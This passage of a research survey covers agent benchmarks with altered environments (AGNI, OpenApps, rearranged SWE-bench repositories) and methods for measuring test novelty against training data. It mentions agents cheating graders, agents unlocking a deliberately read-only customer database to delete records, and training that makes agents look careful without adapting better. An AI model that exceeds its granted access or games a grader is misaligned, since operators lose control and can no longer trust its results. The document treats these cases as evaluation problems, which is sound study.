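7. GPT-5.5 reviews the new attempts. AGNI rejects the change if any successful attempt shows no sign of adapting to it, or if any attempt tries to cheat the grader.

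Singh and colleagues assembled 345 test pairs from three existing task collections: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each pair has a base version and a novel version. They had GPT-5.5 rate each change from 1 to 5 for how plausibly it could occur in practice, and 72% scored 4 or 5.

AGNI's definition of success can conflict with caution. Restoring write access is a sensible repair if the directory became read-only by accident, but an administrator may have locked it on purpose. An agent that stopped to ask would fail the task, while one that unlocked a read-only customer database to delete duplicate records would count as having adapted. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a successful strategy may break operational rules, and suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access limits. Until such tests exist, a high score on AGNI's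 novel tasks does not show whether an agent is careful.

### Which agents adapted

Singh and colleagues tested seven models, with five attempts at each task. The table gives success rates on Endless Terminals in percent and the gaps on all three collections in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Novel | Gap | Gap, TB-Lite | Gap, Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
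| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Every model did worse on the novel tasks, but the base scores don't predict by how much. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the original environments but scored more than 12 points below both in the changed ones.

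The gap can also be misleading when models start with different success rates. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps, but GPT-OSS-120B started at 28.0% and lost more than half of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 started at 73.8% and lost about a sixth.

On Endless Terminals, telling the agents about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance, though the agents may still have noticed it once they ran into it.

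To find out where the agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs. An agent "recognized" a change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause, and "revised" its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. As an agent, GPT-5.5 recognized the change in 80.6% of runs, diagnosed it in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 recognized the change almost as often, in 80.0% of runs, but diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. In 40.7% of runs, Grok-4.20 repeated a method that had already failed, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

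However, GPT-5.5 used high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran in a non-reasoning mode. GPT-5.5 also created the tasks and judged the runs, including its own. Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals with its reasoning turned off. More reasoning narrowed GPT-5.4-mini's gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points, but Kimi-2.6 did worse on novel tasks at high effort than at medium effort.

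These labels would be useful in an experiment on caution. An agent that starts checking its work only after it recognizes a change is reacting to something it has seen, while one that checks more from the first step may be reacting to the unfamiliar look of the environment. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of caution, because the models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on novel tasks, and at least some of those turns went into repairing the problem.

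### What the gap does not estimate

AGNI keeps a change only if it defeats the original solution, but many ordinary software updates leave an agent's strategy intact. The gap therefore doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary updates. If one update in fifty broke something an agent relies on and lowered its success rate by 30.7 points, and the other 49 had no effect, the average loss would be about 0.6 points.

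AGNI also discards changes that GPT-5.5 couldn't overcome in eight attempts, which removes some of the hardest cases. Singh and colleagues then chose the final test pairs to cover a range of difficulty and plausibility. The average gap partly reflects that choice, so it is better for comparing agents on the same pairs than for predicting how often agents will fail in use.

Training can improve an agent but widen the gap between its success in original and changed environments. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 8,000 unaltered tasks. Its success rate on the Endless Terminals test rose from 36.3% to 56.9% in the original environments, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% in the changed ones, so the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of those same tasks, success in the changed test environments reached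 27.6% and the gap shrank to 28.6 points. The test tasks were not in the training set, but this model had already seen other altered environments during training.

Training can also make an agent look more careful without making it adapt better. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues rewarded an agent for recovering from errors and for checking its work after its last change to the environment. The share of runs with this final check rose from 49.4% to 87.3%, but success on novel tasks barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%. An experimenter who treats final checks as a sign of caution needs to know whether the developer rewarded the agent for making them.

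### Format changes with little effect

Other changes hardly affect agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

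In τ-bench, they altered the names and formats in the tools and their replies. A reply about a flight, for example, changed in four ways:

| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| `flight_number` | `flightNumber` |
| `14:00:00` | `2:00 PM` |
| `confirmed` | `CONFIRMED` |
| The flight's details alone | The same details inside a wrapper that also reports "success" |

Rabanser and colleagues also renamed the tools' inputs. As in PIPE, a layer of software translated the agent's calls back, so the airline's database worked as before. In GAIA, they changed the wording and format of the questions as well as the tools' output, so the GAIA part of the test covers more than changes to the environment.

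They measured environment robustness as

R_env = min(Acc_pert / Acc_0, 1),

where Acc_0 is the agent's accuracy under normal conditions and Acc_pert its accuracy after the changes. On τ-bench most models scored close to 1, and on GAIA the scores were also high. Rewording the user's instructions revealed much larger differences between models.

Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements. If an agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the ratio is 1.2, but R_env is 1, the same as for an agent that the changes didn't affect. Some of the PIPE results showed such improvements.

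The cap also biases averages downwards. Suppose the changes have no real effect, but by chance one model goes from 50% to 45% and another from 50% to 55%. The ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, which average 1. Capping the second ratio at 1 lowers the average to 0.95, as if the changes had done some harm. Differences of this size easily arise by chance on a set of 26 tasks, where each task is worth nearly 4 percentage points. Reporting the uncapped ratio next to the two accuracies would avoid both problems.

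### Why the two results are compatible

Singh and colleagues' averages on Endless Terminals give a ratio of 53.4 / 84.1, or about 0.63, far below the scores of most models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. But Rabanser and colleagues chose changes that preserve the meaning of what the agent reads, and kept them whether or not they hurt performance, while Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made a working solution fail. An agent can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, because it needs a new plan when the directory it is saving to is locked, but not when a time reads "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

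A format change can belong to either group, depending on what reads the data. In τ-bench, the language model reads the flight's departure time and understands it in either format. In the log-counting task, a search program reads the file and can't match words in a different encoding. Another of Singh and colleagues' tasks has a CSV table of three software releases, with the column headings repeated before the last one. A person or a model reading the table would skip the extra headings, but a script that skips only the first line treats them as a fourth release. So an agent that works mostly through scripts is more vulnerable to small format changes than its reading ability suggests.

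Rabanser and colleagues note that their changes leave out reorganized databases, new API versions and shifting document layouts, all of which agents encounter in real use. The high scores show only that most of these models tolerate the particular format and naming changes in the test.

### Rearranged code repositories

Li and colleagues changed whole code repositories while keeping the programs' behaviour the same. They started from SWE-bench Verified and made three changes to each of its Python projects:

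- When one file uses code from a library, it normally names that library directly. Li and colleagues routed each such link through a chain of four extra files.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing, put a module with the old name in its place that passes everything on to the renamed file, and added fake files nearby that resemble it.
- They moved constant values out of the code and into separate data files.

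They then ran the projects' tests to check that the programs worked as before. Across eight models, the average share of problems solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files an agent opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative drop in score, from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 had the largest, from 38.4% to 18.2%.

These changes are superficial because the programs behave identically, but they also create more work. An agent that used to find a value in the file it was editing now has to open another file to read it, so the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and added difficulty. Some of the drop may also occur because models can rely less on what they memorized, since SWE-bench's projects are public. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy without seeing how the project was organized,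 and renaming that file makes such a memory less useful.

The new structure makes more reading necessary, so the rise in opened files is not by itself evidence of caution, even though careful agents also read more before editing. Li and colleagues also found that agents became more likely to follow one search with another and less likely to go from searching to editing. They interpret this as a failure to organize what the agents had read. An experimenter using such a repository to study caution would have to work out how many files the task now requires and count only the reading beyond that.

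Li and colleagues also built new tasks from the altered projects, such as restoring a missing link in one of the chains. The average success rate across all the tasks in this second test was 25.3%. Most of the agents were now doing a different job, so the drop from the original 66.8% isn't an adaptation gap. An explanation raised the share of broken chains that GPT-5 repaired from 11% to 82%. It summarized how Li and colleagues had rearranged the project, but it also described the relations needed for the solution, so it revealed more than AGNI's disclosed instructions do.

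### Restyled screens

Agents that operate software through its graphical interface depend on how the screen looks, which changes often. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, whose appearance and content an experimenter can change with a settings file. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. Some versions had a dark theme or a hard-to-read font, and others had German text, long descriptions or misleading messages.

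Over more than 10,000 runs, the average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 63% to 4% across versions of the environment. Claude 4 Sonnet was steadier overall, but its success rate at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%. For three of the agents, results varied more than twice as much across versions as across repeated runs in one version, so chance alone doesn't explain the range.

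No version was hardest for every agent. The dark theme clearly hurt UI-TARS, which sees only the screen image, but the other agents didn't show this pattern. Some agents did worse with German text and others did better. Testing one agent on one altered version could therefore be misleading about how altered screens affect agents in general.

The versions also differ in more than familiarity. One misleading message is a banner stating that the task is already complete. An agent that stops there has been given false information, and it might make the same mistake in a familiar app. Kimi-VL did worst with German text and with deceptive descriptions, so its lowest scores don't measure only how well it handles a new design.

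Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested the visual changes separately in *GUI-Perturbed*. They took 390 single steps from saved web pages, each of which requires a model to click on one element. They restyled the pages and reordered their buttons, reduced the zoom to 70%, or shrank the text. They also used both direct instructions, which name the target ("click the Submit button"), and relational ones, which describe its position ("click the button above Email"). The table shows how many percentage points three related 7-billion-parameter models lost through each visual change, with direct and then relational instructions. A negative number is a gain.

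| Model | 70% zoom | Restyled | Smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.3 / 4.9 | 2.8 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 6.2 / 5.4 | 2.4 / 1.0 | −0.8 / 0.0 |
| GTA1 | 3.6 / 7.9 | 1.3 / −0.3 | 0.4 / 1.8 |

Switching from direct to relational instructions lowered scores far more, by 27 to 56 points. That switch makes the task harder whether or not the page is familiar.

The average effects of restyling pages were close to zero, but many individual results changed. Across all its tests on restyled pages, GTA1 missed 126 targets that it had hit on the original pages and hit 118 that it had missed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

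Wang and colleagues conclude from the zoom results that the models rely on remembered positions at a fixed scale, but smaller targets may be a simpler explanation. At 70% zoom, a button has about half its original area, so the same small error in aim is more likely to miss it. In a graphical version of the customer database, an agent at 70% zoom might delete the wrong customer because it clicked one row too low. Before counting that as carelessness, the experimenter should check which row the agent meant to click.

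Ishmam and Marino built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. They modelled most versions on different eras of web design and kept the tasks and underlying data the same. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. Agents that worked from the page's text became brittle after fine-tuning on a single version. Training on several versions with a richer record of a stronger agent's work raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%.

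Ishmam and Marino point out that current models have probably trained more on modern-looking sites, which would make older designs less familiar. But older pages also have simpler code and often fewer distractions, which can make them easier for an agent that reads text. Such an agent might do equally well on old and new designs because the simpler code makes up for the unfamiliar design.

*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that people's own records and histories also shape what an app displays, but existing robustness studies concentrate on artificial or temporary changes. Two customer databases can have the same software and buttons, while one holds twelve tidy entries and the other holds years of duplicates and half-finished notes. An agent trained on the tidy one may find the other much less familiar.

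## How can the distance between a test and the training data be estimated?

The methods described so far produce unfamiliar tools and environments but do not measure how unfamiliar they are to a particular agent. To estimate this, some researchers compare the test with the training text, while others use only the model's probabilities or output.

Researchers can compare a test with the training text only if developers have published that text, as they have for the Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM model families. Most of these models are small, but researchers can use them to check what an estimate measures before relying on it for a model whose training data is secret.

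### Counting exact matches

The simplest estimate counts how many short strings in the test also occur in the training text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. For a text x and a training corpus C,

unseen share(x) = (n-grams in x that never occur in C) / (all n-grams in x).

The description of `delete_record` includes the sentence "A deleted record can be restored for 30 days". If each word counts as one token, the sentence contains six 4-grams, from "A deleted record can" to "restored for 30 days". If the corpus contains three of them, the unseen share is 0.5. With n = 1 it would be 0, since all of these words are common, and with n = 9 it would probably be 1, because the only 9-gram is the whole sentence.

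The choice of n therefore matters a lot. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Beyond Memorization* on stories, lines of poetry and solutions to practical problems. They chose n = 4, 5 and 6 because the corpora contained nearly all shorter strings and almost no longer ones.

The estimate also depends on the corpus. In the same study, 36% of the 4-grams in human-written solutions to the practical problems did not appear in Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, and 48% did not appear in the Pile, on which Pythia trained. Dolma is several times larger, so it contains more strings. A tool description could likewise score as more novel for one model than for another merely because the second model's corpus is bigger.

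A fixed n also wastes information, because a nine-token match is stronger evidence than a four-token one. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, look for the longest match instead. Their ∞-gram model predicts each token wᵢ from the longest stretch of text directly before it that occurs in the corpus:

P∞(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = cnt(s wᵢ) / cnt(s)

Here s is that longest stretch, and cnt is the number of times a string occurs in the corpus. The "effective n" is the length of s plus one.

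Suppose we want the probability of "days" after "A deleted record can be restored for 30". The search drops words from the left until it finds a match. If "can be restored for 30" never occurs but "be restored for 30" occurs 12 times, the matched text s has four words and the effective n is 5. If "days" comes next in 9 of those 12 cases, its probability is 9/12 = 0.75. The search stops at the first match, even if the word in question never follows it in the corpus. For example, the first match for the words before "vanishes" in the description of the invented tool `sink_record` might be "level ten it". If the corpus contains that phrase five times but never with "vanishes" as the next word, the probability of "vanishes" is zero.

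The infini-gram software counts strings quickly by keeping a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "be restored for 30" are next to each other in this list, so finding the first and the last gives the count. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A later system, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), extends exact search to web-scale collections and also retrieves the matching documents.

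Long matches are rare even for ordinary writing. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written text with a corpus that didn't contain it and found a median effective n of 7, which means at least half of the tokens had a preceding match of six tokens or fewer. A tool description with no long match in the training text may therefore be no more unfamiliar than any other new paragraph.

Tool calls can distort the counts in the opposite direction. According to *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a call consists largely of braces, quotation marks, colons and short names, and sequences of these are among the most frequent in code. Most of the short n-grams in `{"name": "tool_2c9f", "arguments": {"x": 17}}` would match the training data regardless of what the tool does. Researchers who count n-grams should therefore score a tool's names and description separately from the syntax of the call.

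### Comparing meanings

Exact matching misses test content that appears in the training data in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these "semantic duplicates" in the training data of Olmo 3. A training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one pair, two Python functions flatten a nested list, but one uses a stack of unfinished items and the other calls itself on each inner list.

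A search of all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data found at least one semantic duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. A standard filter that looks for shared 13-grams would have removed only 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.09% of the CodeForces ones. The developers' own filter, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes as removing documents that overlap with benchmark texts, would have removed no more.

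To find duplicates like these, researchers use embeddings. An embedding model φ turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the semantic novelty of a text x as its distance from the nearest document in the corpus:

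novelty(x) = min (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(d))), taken over every document d in C.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "Deletes the record with this id" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a manual page about erasing database rows has (0.6, 0.8), and an essay about record shops has (0, 1). The similarities are 0.96 and 0.6, so the distances are 0.04 and 0.4. If the corpus held only these two documents, the sentence's novelty would be 0.04.

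The formula closely resembles Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty, but it uses the training text instead of the agent's whole experience, and a general-purpose similarity score instead of a task-specific measure of difference.

Comparing every passage with trillions of tokens in detail would be too slow, so Davydov and colleagues work in three stages:

1. A fast embedding search retrieves the 100 most similar passages in the corpus.
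2. A slower, more precise model compares these with pieces of the text that are 50 to 500 tokens long.
3. They divide each score by the median score of human-written text from outside the corpus.

The third stage is necessary because raw similarity scores depend on the length and subject of the text. If a text scores 0.72 and comparable new human writing typically scores 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.9, which means the text is somewhat further from the training data than is typical for such writing. Applying this method to tool schemas would require a similar reference, such as schemas people wrote after the model's training ended.

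In experiments on SmolLM and SmolLM2, the models' continuations of human-written text were about as far from the training data as new human writing, or slightly closer. Text the models wrote without context was closer still. Because the method captures paraphrase, it also showed that the models reuse much longer stretches of content than earlier n-gram studies had found. But nonsense scores as highly novel, since nothing in the corpus resembles it. Davydov and colleagues therefore kept only correct answers when they compared kinds of task.

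### When a near neighbour is not preparation

Two texts can be close in meaning without one being useful preparation for the other. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the pairs they examined with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were semantic duplicates, while almost none of those with low similarity were. Pages about deleting database records and pages about recovering them share most of their vocabulary, so an embedding may place them close together even though the difference is crucial to a careful agent.

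The same researchers tested whether similar training items improve a model's performance. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed when they instead used the non-duplicate items in the training corpus that were most similar to MuSR. They conclude that similarity of topic isn't enough to improve performance. That seems right for MuSR, but the most similar items in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so non-duplicates with a similarity of 0.8 might still help.

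In their experiment, a model trained on duplicates of half the problems improved just as much on the other half, for which the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates. The model had presumably learned something that all the problems share, such as their format or a method for solving them. Agents may likewise have learned what invented apps from one generator have in common. The distance to the single nearest document doesn't capture this shared structure well, and it is the same whether the corpus contains one document at that distance or ten thousand.

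### Rare strings and new ideas

Two studies of prose suggest that a text with many unseen strings may not be novel in a deeper sense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers made 8,618 annotations of expressions in passages by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original, meaningful by itself and natural in its context. The researchers measured n-gram novelty with perplexity, an average of how improbable the words are, computed from ∞-gram probabilities.

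An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Writers judged only about 9% of the expressions in the quarter with the highest n-gram novelty creative, but this is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems, because they judged only about 7% of all expressions creative. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, which is stronger evidence that a familiar string can express a new idea.

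Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, built a procedure that steers a model towards less probable words. The procedure roughly doubled the share of 4-grams in the text that were absent from OLMo 2's training corpus, but made no detectable difference to the ideas.

These studies concern stories and other prose, and their readers judged whether the text was original, not whether it would be hard for a model to handle. Still, they apply to a renamed tool whose function is unchanged.

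### Counts and similarities for APIs

A few studies apply such measures to software. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 programming tasks that require APIs from various providers. It estimates how familiar each API is by searching The Stack v2, a large open collection of code, for function definitions and calls with the same name in relevant files. Code models did well on frequent APIs, but a much smaller share of their calls to rare ones were valid.

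This is the most direct evidence that a tool's frequency in public code helps predict how well a model can use it. But the researchers observed the frequencies rather than setting them, so rare APIs may differ from common ones in other ways, such as having worse documentation or less predictable names. They also used The Stack v2 as a proxy for each model's real training data, which usually contains much more than public code.

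*To See is Not to Master* (2026), a study of how to teach models to use private code libraries, checks how closely its training examples resemble the test tasks. It compares the wording of the tasks and the code of the solutions by cosine similarity. It also computes the percentage of training examples that use exactly the same set of APIs as some test task. For the customer database, "remove the duplicate customers" and "clear out last year's test accounts" differ in wording but might both need `find_records` and `delete_record`. Comparing embeddings of the requests could miss this overlap, while an exact comparison of API sets would find it. Neither measure accounts for the order of the calls.

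Word frequencies from public sources are a cruder substitute for secret training data. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, score a sentence x of K words by the geometric mean of the words' frequencies:

sfreq(x) = (f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(x_K))^(1/K)

In one study, GPT-4o mini rewrote questions in more and less common words, and the researchers kept only pairs that three annotators considered equivalent. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly in common wording and 63.6% in rare wording. The rare versions were also about two school grades harder to read, so unfamiliar words may not be the only cause of the lower score.

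The dataset includes a little over a hundred pairs of tool-use requests, in which the user's phrasing varies but the tool does not. The formula ignores word order, so it gives "delete the record after the backup" and "delete the backup after the record" the same score. It would also work badly on tool names, because a single string with a frequency of zero, such as `tool_2c9f`, makes the whole product zero. Lu and colleagues propose a correction for such cases that adds frequencies from text generated by the model.

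None of these studies compares a complete agent run, including the tool calls and their replies, to training data. Such a comparison would need a record of the tool use that the developer trained the model on, and public text contains few such logs.

### Perplexity

Perplexity can also come from the language model under test, so that no training corpus is necessary. For a text of N tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

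where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The quantity −log p for a single token or word is its surprisal. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model reads `delete_record` as three tokens, `delete`, `_` and `record`, and assigns them probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. In `tool_2c9f`, the model might assign `tool` a probability of 1/4, the underscore 1/2, and each of the last four characters 1/16. The perplexity is then about 9. It is higher because the last four characters are random, and it would be the same whether the tool deleted a record or did something no software has done before.

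Words can also have high surprisal just because they are rare. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, examined this with 15,155 metaphorical words that people had rated for novelty. They computed each word's surprisal with eight Pythia models, and with the smallest model at 154 points in its training. They also counted how often each word occurs in general English and in Pythia's training data.

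Frequency alone predicted the ratings better than surprisal from any of the models. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.66 for general English and 0.63 for Pythia's own data, compared with 0.45 for surprisal from the smallest model at the end of training. Early in training, surprisal's correlation with the ratings was 0.62, but its correlation with frequency was 0.95. Momen and Zarrieß warn that a strong link between surprisal and novelty may therefore be weak evidence of how predictable a word is in its context.

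The ratings came from people judging metaphors, but the same confound could affect tool names. `purge_record` would probably have a higher surprisal than `delete_record` because "purge" is a rarer word, even if both tools appeared equally often in the training data. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing names made of equally common words. They should also measure perplexity where a tool's name first appears, because once `tool_2c9f` is in the schema, a model can easily predict the same string when it writes the call.

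Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, ran the test that comes closest to the conditions an agent works in. They rewrote one set of tools in 32 equivalent ways, for example by merging many tools into one or by splitting a single action into several calls. They then tested whether a measure that took little compute could predict which versions would be difficult for each of nine models. One candidate was the likelihood the model assigned to the correct calls for a few dozen simple instructions.

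| Measure | Average rank correlation with success on the full set of tasks |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct calls | 0.52 |
| Following the calling rules on simple instructions | 0.57 |
| Success on 36 real tasks | 0.72 |
| Success on about 100 real tasks | 0.81 |
| Success on 800 real tasks | 0.92 |

Likelihood was a moderate guide at best, and a similarly small sample of real tasks did better. Liu, Tan and colleagues found that models often follow a calling procedure correctly in isolated calls but fail to follow it during a longer task. A probability computed separately for each call doesn't capture this effect of the longer task. Their experiment also concerns difficulty, which isn't the same as unfamiliarity.

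Asking a model directly what it remembers of a tool is even less reliable. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) asked three base models, with no training in following instructions, for the names of particular function parameters in programming libraries that were certainly in their training data. The 1.7, 4 and 8 billion-parameter models got 0, 1 and 4 of 56 questions right. They tended to write out a whole plausible call instead of the one name requested. The models scored low because they couldn't do the test, so their scores aren't evidence that the libraries were new to them.

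### Peakedness and PA-Tool

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. Peakedness needs only sampled output, and it measures how similar a model's answers are when it answers the same question many times. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, use it to find names that suit a given model. They borrowed the idea from a 2024 method for detecting benchmark questions in a model's training data. Their method, PA-Tool, renames each tool and parameter as follows:

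1. The model reads a description of what the tool does and proposes a name. It does this N times with some randomness, normally 32 times, which gives the names s₁ to s_N. It also proposes one name without randomness, always choosing the most probable token.
2. For each name, PA-Tool counts how many of the other names are nearly the same.
3. The name with the highest count becomes the tool's new name. In a tie, the winner is the name closest to the one that the model proposed without randomness.

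The count in the second step is the peakedness score:

φ(sᵢ) = number of j ≠ i for which d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ α · ℓ_max

Here d is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. ℓ_max is the length of the longest name in the sample, and α sets how much names can differ and still count as nearly the same. Lee and colleagues use α = 0.2.

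Suppose a model reads "Deletes the record with this id" and proposes five names. The longest, `delete_records`, has 14 characters, so the threshold is 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 edits.

| Proposed name | Other names within 2.8 edits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_record` | The second `delete_record` (0 edits), `delete_records` (1) | 2 |
| `delete_record` | The first `delete_record` (0), `delete_records` (1) | 2 |
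| `delete_records` | Both copies of `delete_record` (1 each) | 2 |
| `remove_record` | None; the nearest is 4 edits away | 0 |
| `purge_entry` | None; the nearest is at least 8 edits away | 0 |

`delete_record` and `delete_records` tie at 2. If the model picks `delete_record` with randomness turned off, that name wins because it is 0 edits away and the plural is 1 edit away. `remove_record` is an ordinary name, but it gets the same score as `purge_entry` because edit distance compares spelling and ignores meaning.

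### Does peakedness track training?

To test whether peakedness rises with exposure, Lee and colleagues trained four small models on tool schemas and user requests for up to 100 passes through the data. Peakedness for the tools' names rose in all four models, by up to 25.8%. This supports the hypothesis, but the effect is modest for so much repetition, and few real tools can have appeared that often in pretraining. Training may also have made the models' answers generally more uniform. A comparison with tools left out of the training would show how much of the rise was specific to the tools the models had seen.

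The renaming itself often worked well. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the largest gains and one loss. The first four rows come from MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, and the last comes from RoTBench. The final column shows results for a simpler method that picks the name the model proposed most often.

| Model and task | Original names | PA-Tool | Most frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
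| Llama 3.2 3B, recognizing that no tool fits | 43.6 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, recognizing that no tool fits | 78.3 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing several tools | 78.7 | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, choosing several tools | 75.1 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing one tool | 58.1 | 68.6 | 66.7 |

Across the four models and eight tasks in the main experiment, PA-Tool beat the simpler method in 22 of 32 comparisons and lost in 9. Most of the benefit therefore comes from letting the model choose the name, and measuring peakedness adds a little more. On MetaTool, Llama 3.1 8B made 80% fewer calls to plausible tools that didn't exist. Larger models gained less on average, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly benefited.

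Familiarity may not explain all of the improvement, because many of the new names were also more informative, which would help even a model that had never encountered them. For example, PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into letter art, as `ascii_converter`. When three people with software development experience compared old and new names without knowing which was which, they preferred the new name in about half of their responses and the old one in about a tenth.

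### A conventional name is not a known tool

High peakedness shows that a name is conventional to a model for a given description, but not that the tool was in the training data. A private accounting tool called `get_invoice_status`, for example, could score very high even if no model had trained on it, because almost any model given its description would propose that name or a close variant. The names that Qwen2.5 7B chose also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 8 points on one MetaTool task, which suggests that both models had learned the same widespread naming habits.

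The reverse error is also possible, because a model can train on a text without its answers clustering around one answer. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested the detection method that PA-Tool's measure comes from. That method calculates the share of sampled answers that are close to the model's most probable answer. Sela fine-tuned three small Pythia models on benchmark problems, with up to ten copies of each problem in the data, and checked whether the method could distinguish these problems from new ones.

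After light fine-tuning, which adjusted about 0.2% as many values as the model contains, the method was right about half the time, no better than guessing. It succeeded only when training was intensive enough for the model to reproduce answers nearly word for word. Perplexity did better, at least for the largest model and ten copies of each mathematics problem, where it identified 78% of cases correctly after the same light fine-tuning and 100% after heavier training. Sela studied answers of up to 100 tokens from models far smaller than those that run agents, so these figures don't transfer directly to short tool names. But they show that a low peakedness score is weak evidence that something is new to a model.

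PA-Tool also scores only names that the model proposes, but an experimenter usually wants to score a name chosen in advance. The experimenter could adapt the method by counting how many of the model's proposals fall within the threshold of the chosen name. In the five-name example, the original `delete_record` would be close to three proposals and `tool_2c9f` to none, which would confirm that the renaming made the name less conventional for that model.

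### The measures compared

| Measure | Access needed | What it measures | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen n-grams | The training text | The share of short strings that are new | Paraphrases look new, and the syntax of tool calls looks familiar |
| Longest match (∞-gram) | The training text | How much of the preceding text occurs in the corpus, and what follows it there | Even ordinary new text has few long matches |
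| Embedding distance | The training text and an embedding model | Closeness in meaning to the nearest document | A shared topic can pass for a shared task |
| API frequency | A large collection of public code | How often an API's name occurs in code | The model's own training data may differ |
| Perplexity | The model's token probabilities | How predictable a text is to the model | Rare words and random strings raise it, whatever the tool does |
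| Peakedness | Sampled output | How conventional a name is for a description | A new tool can have a conventional name |

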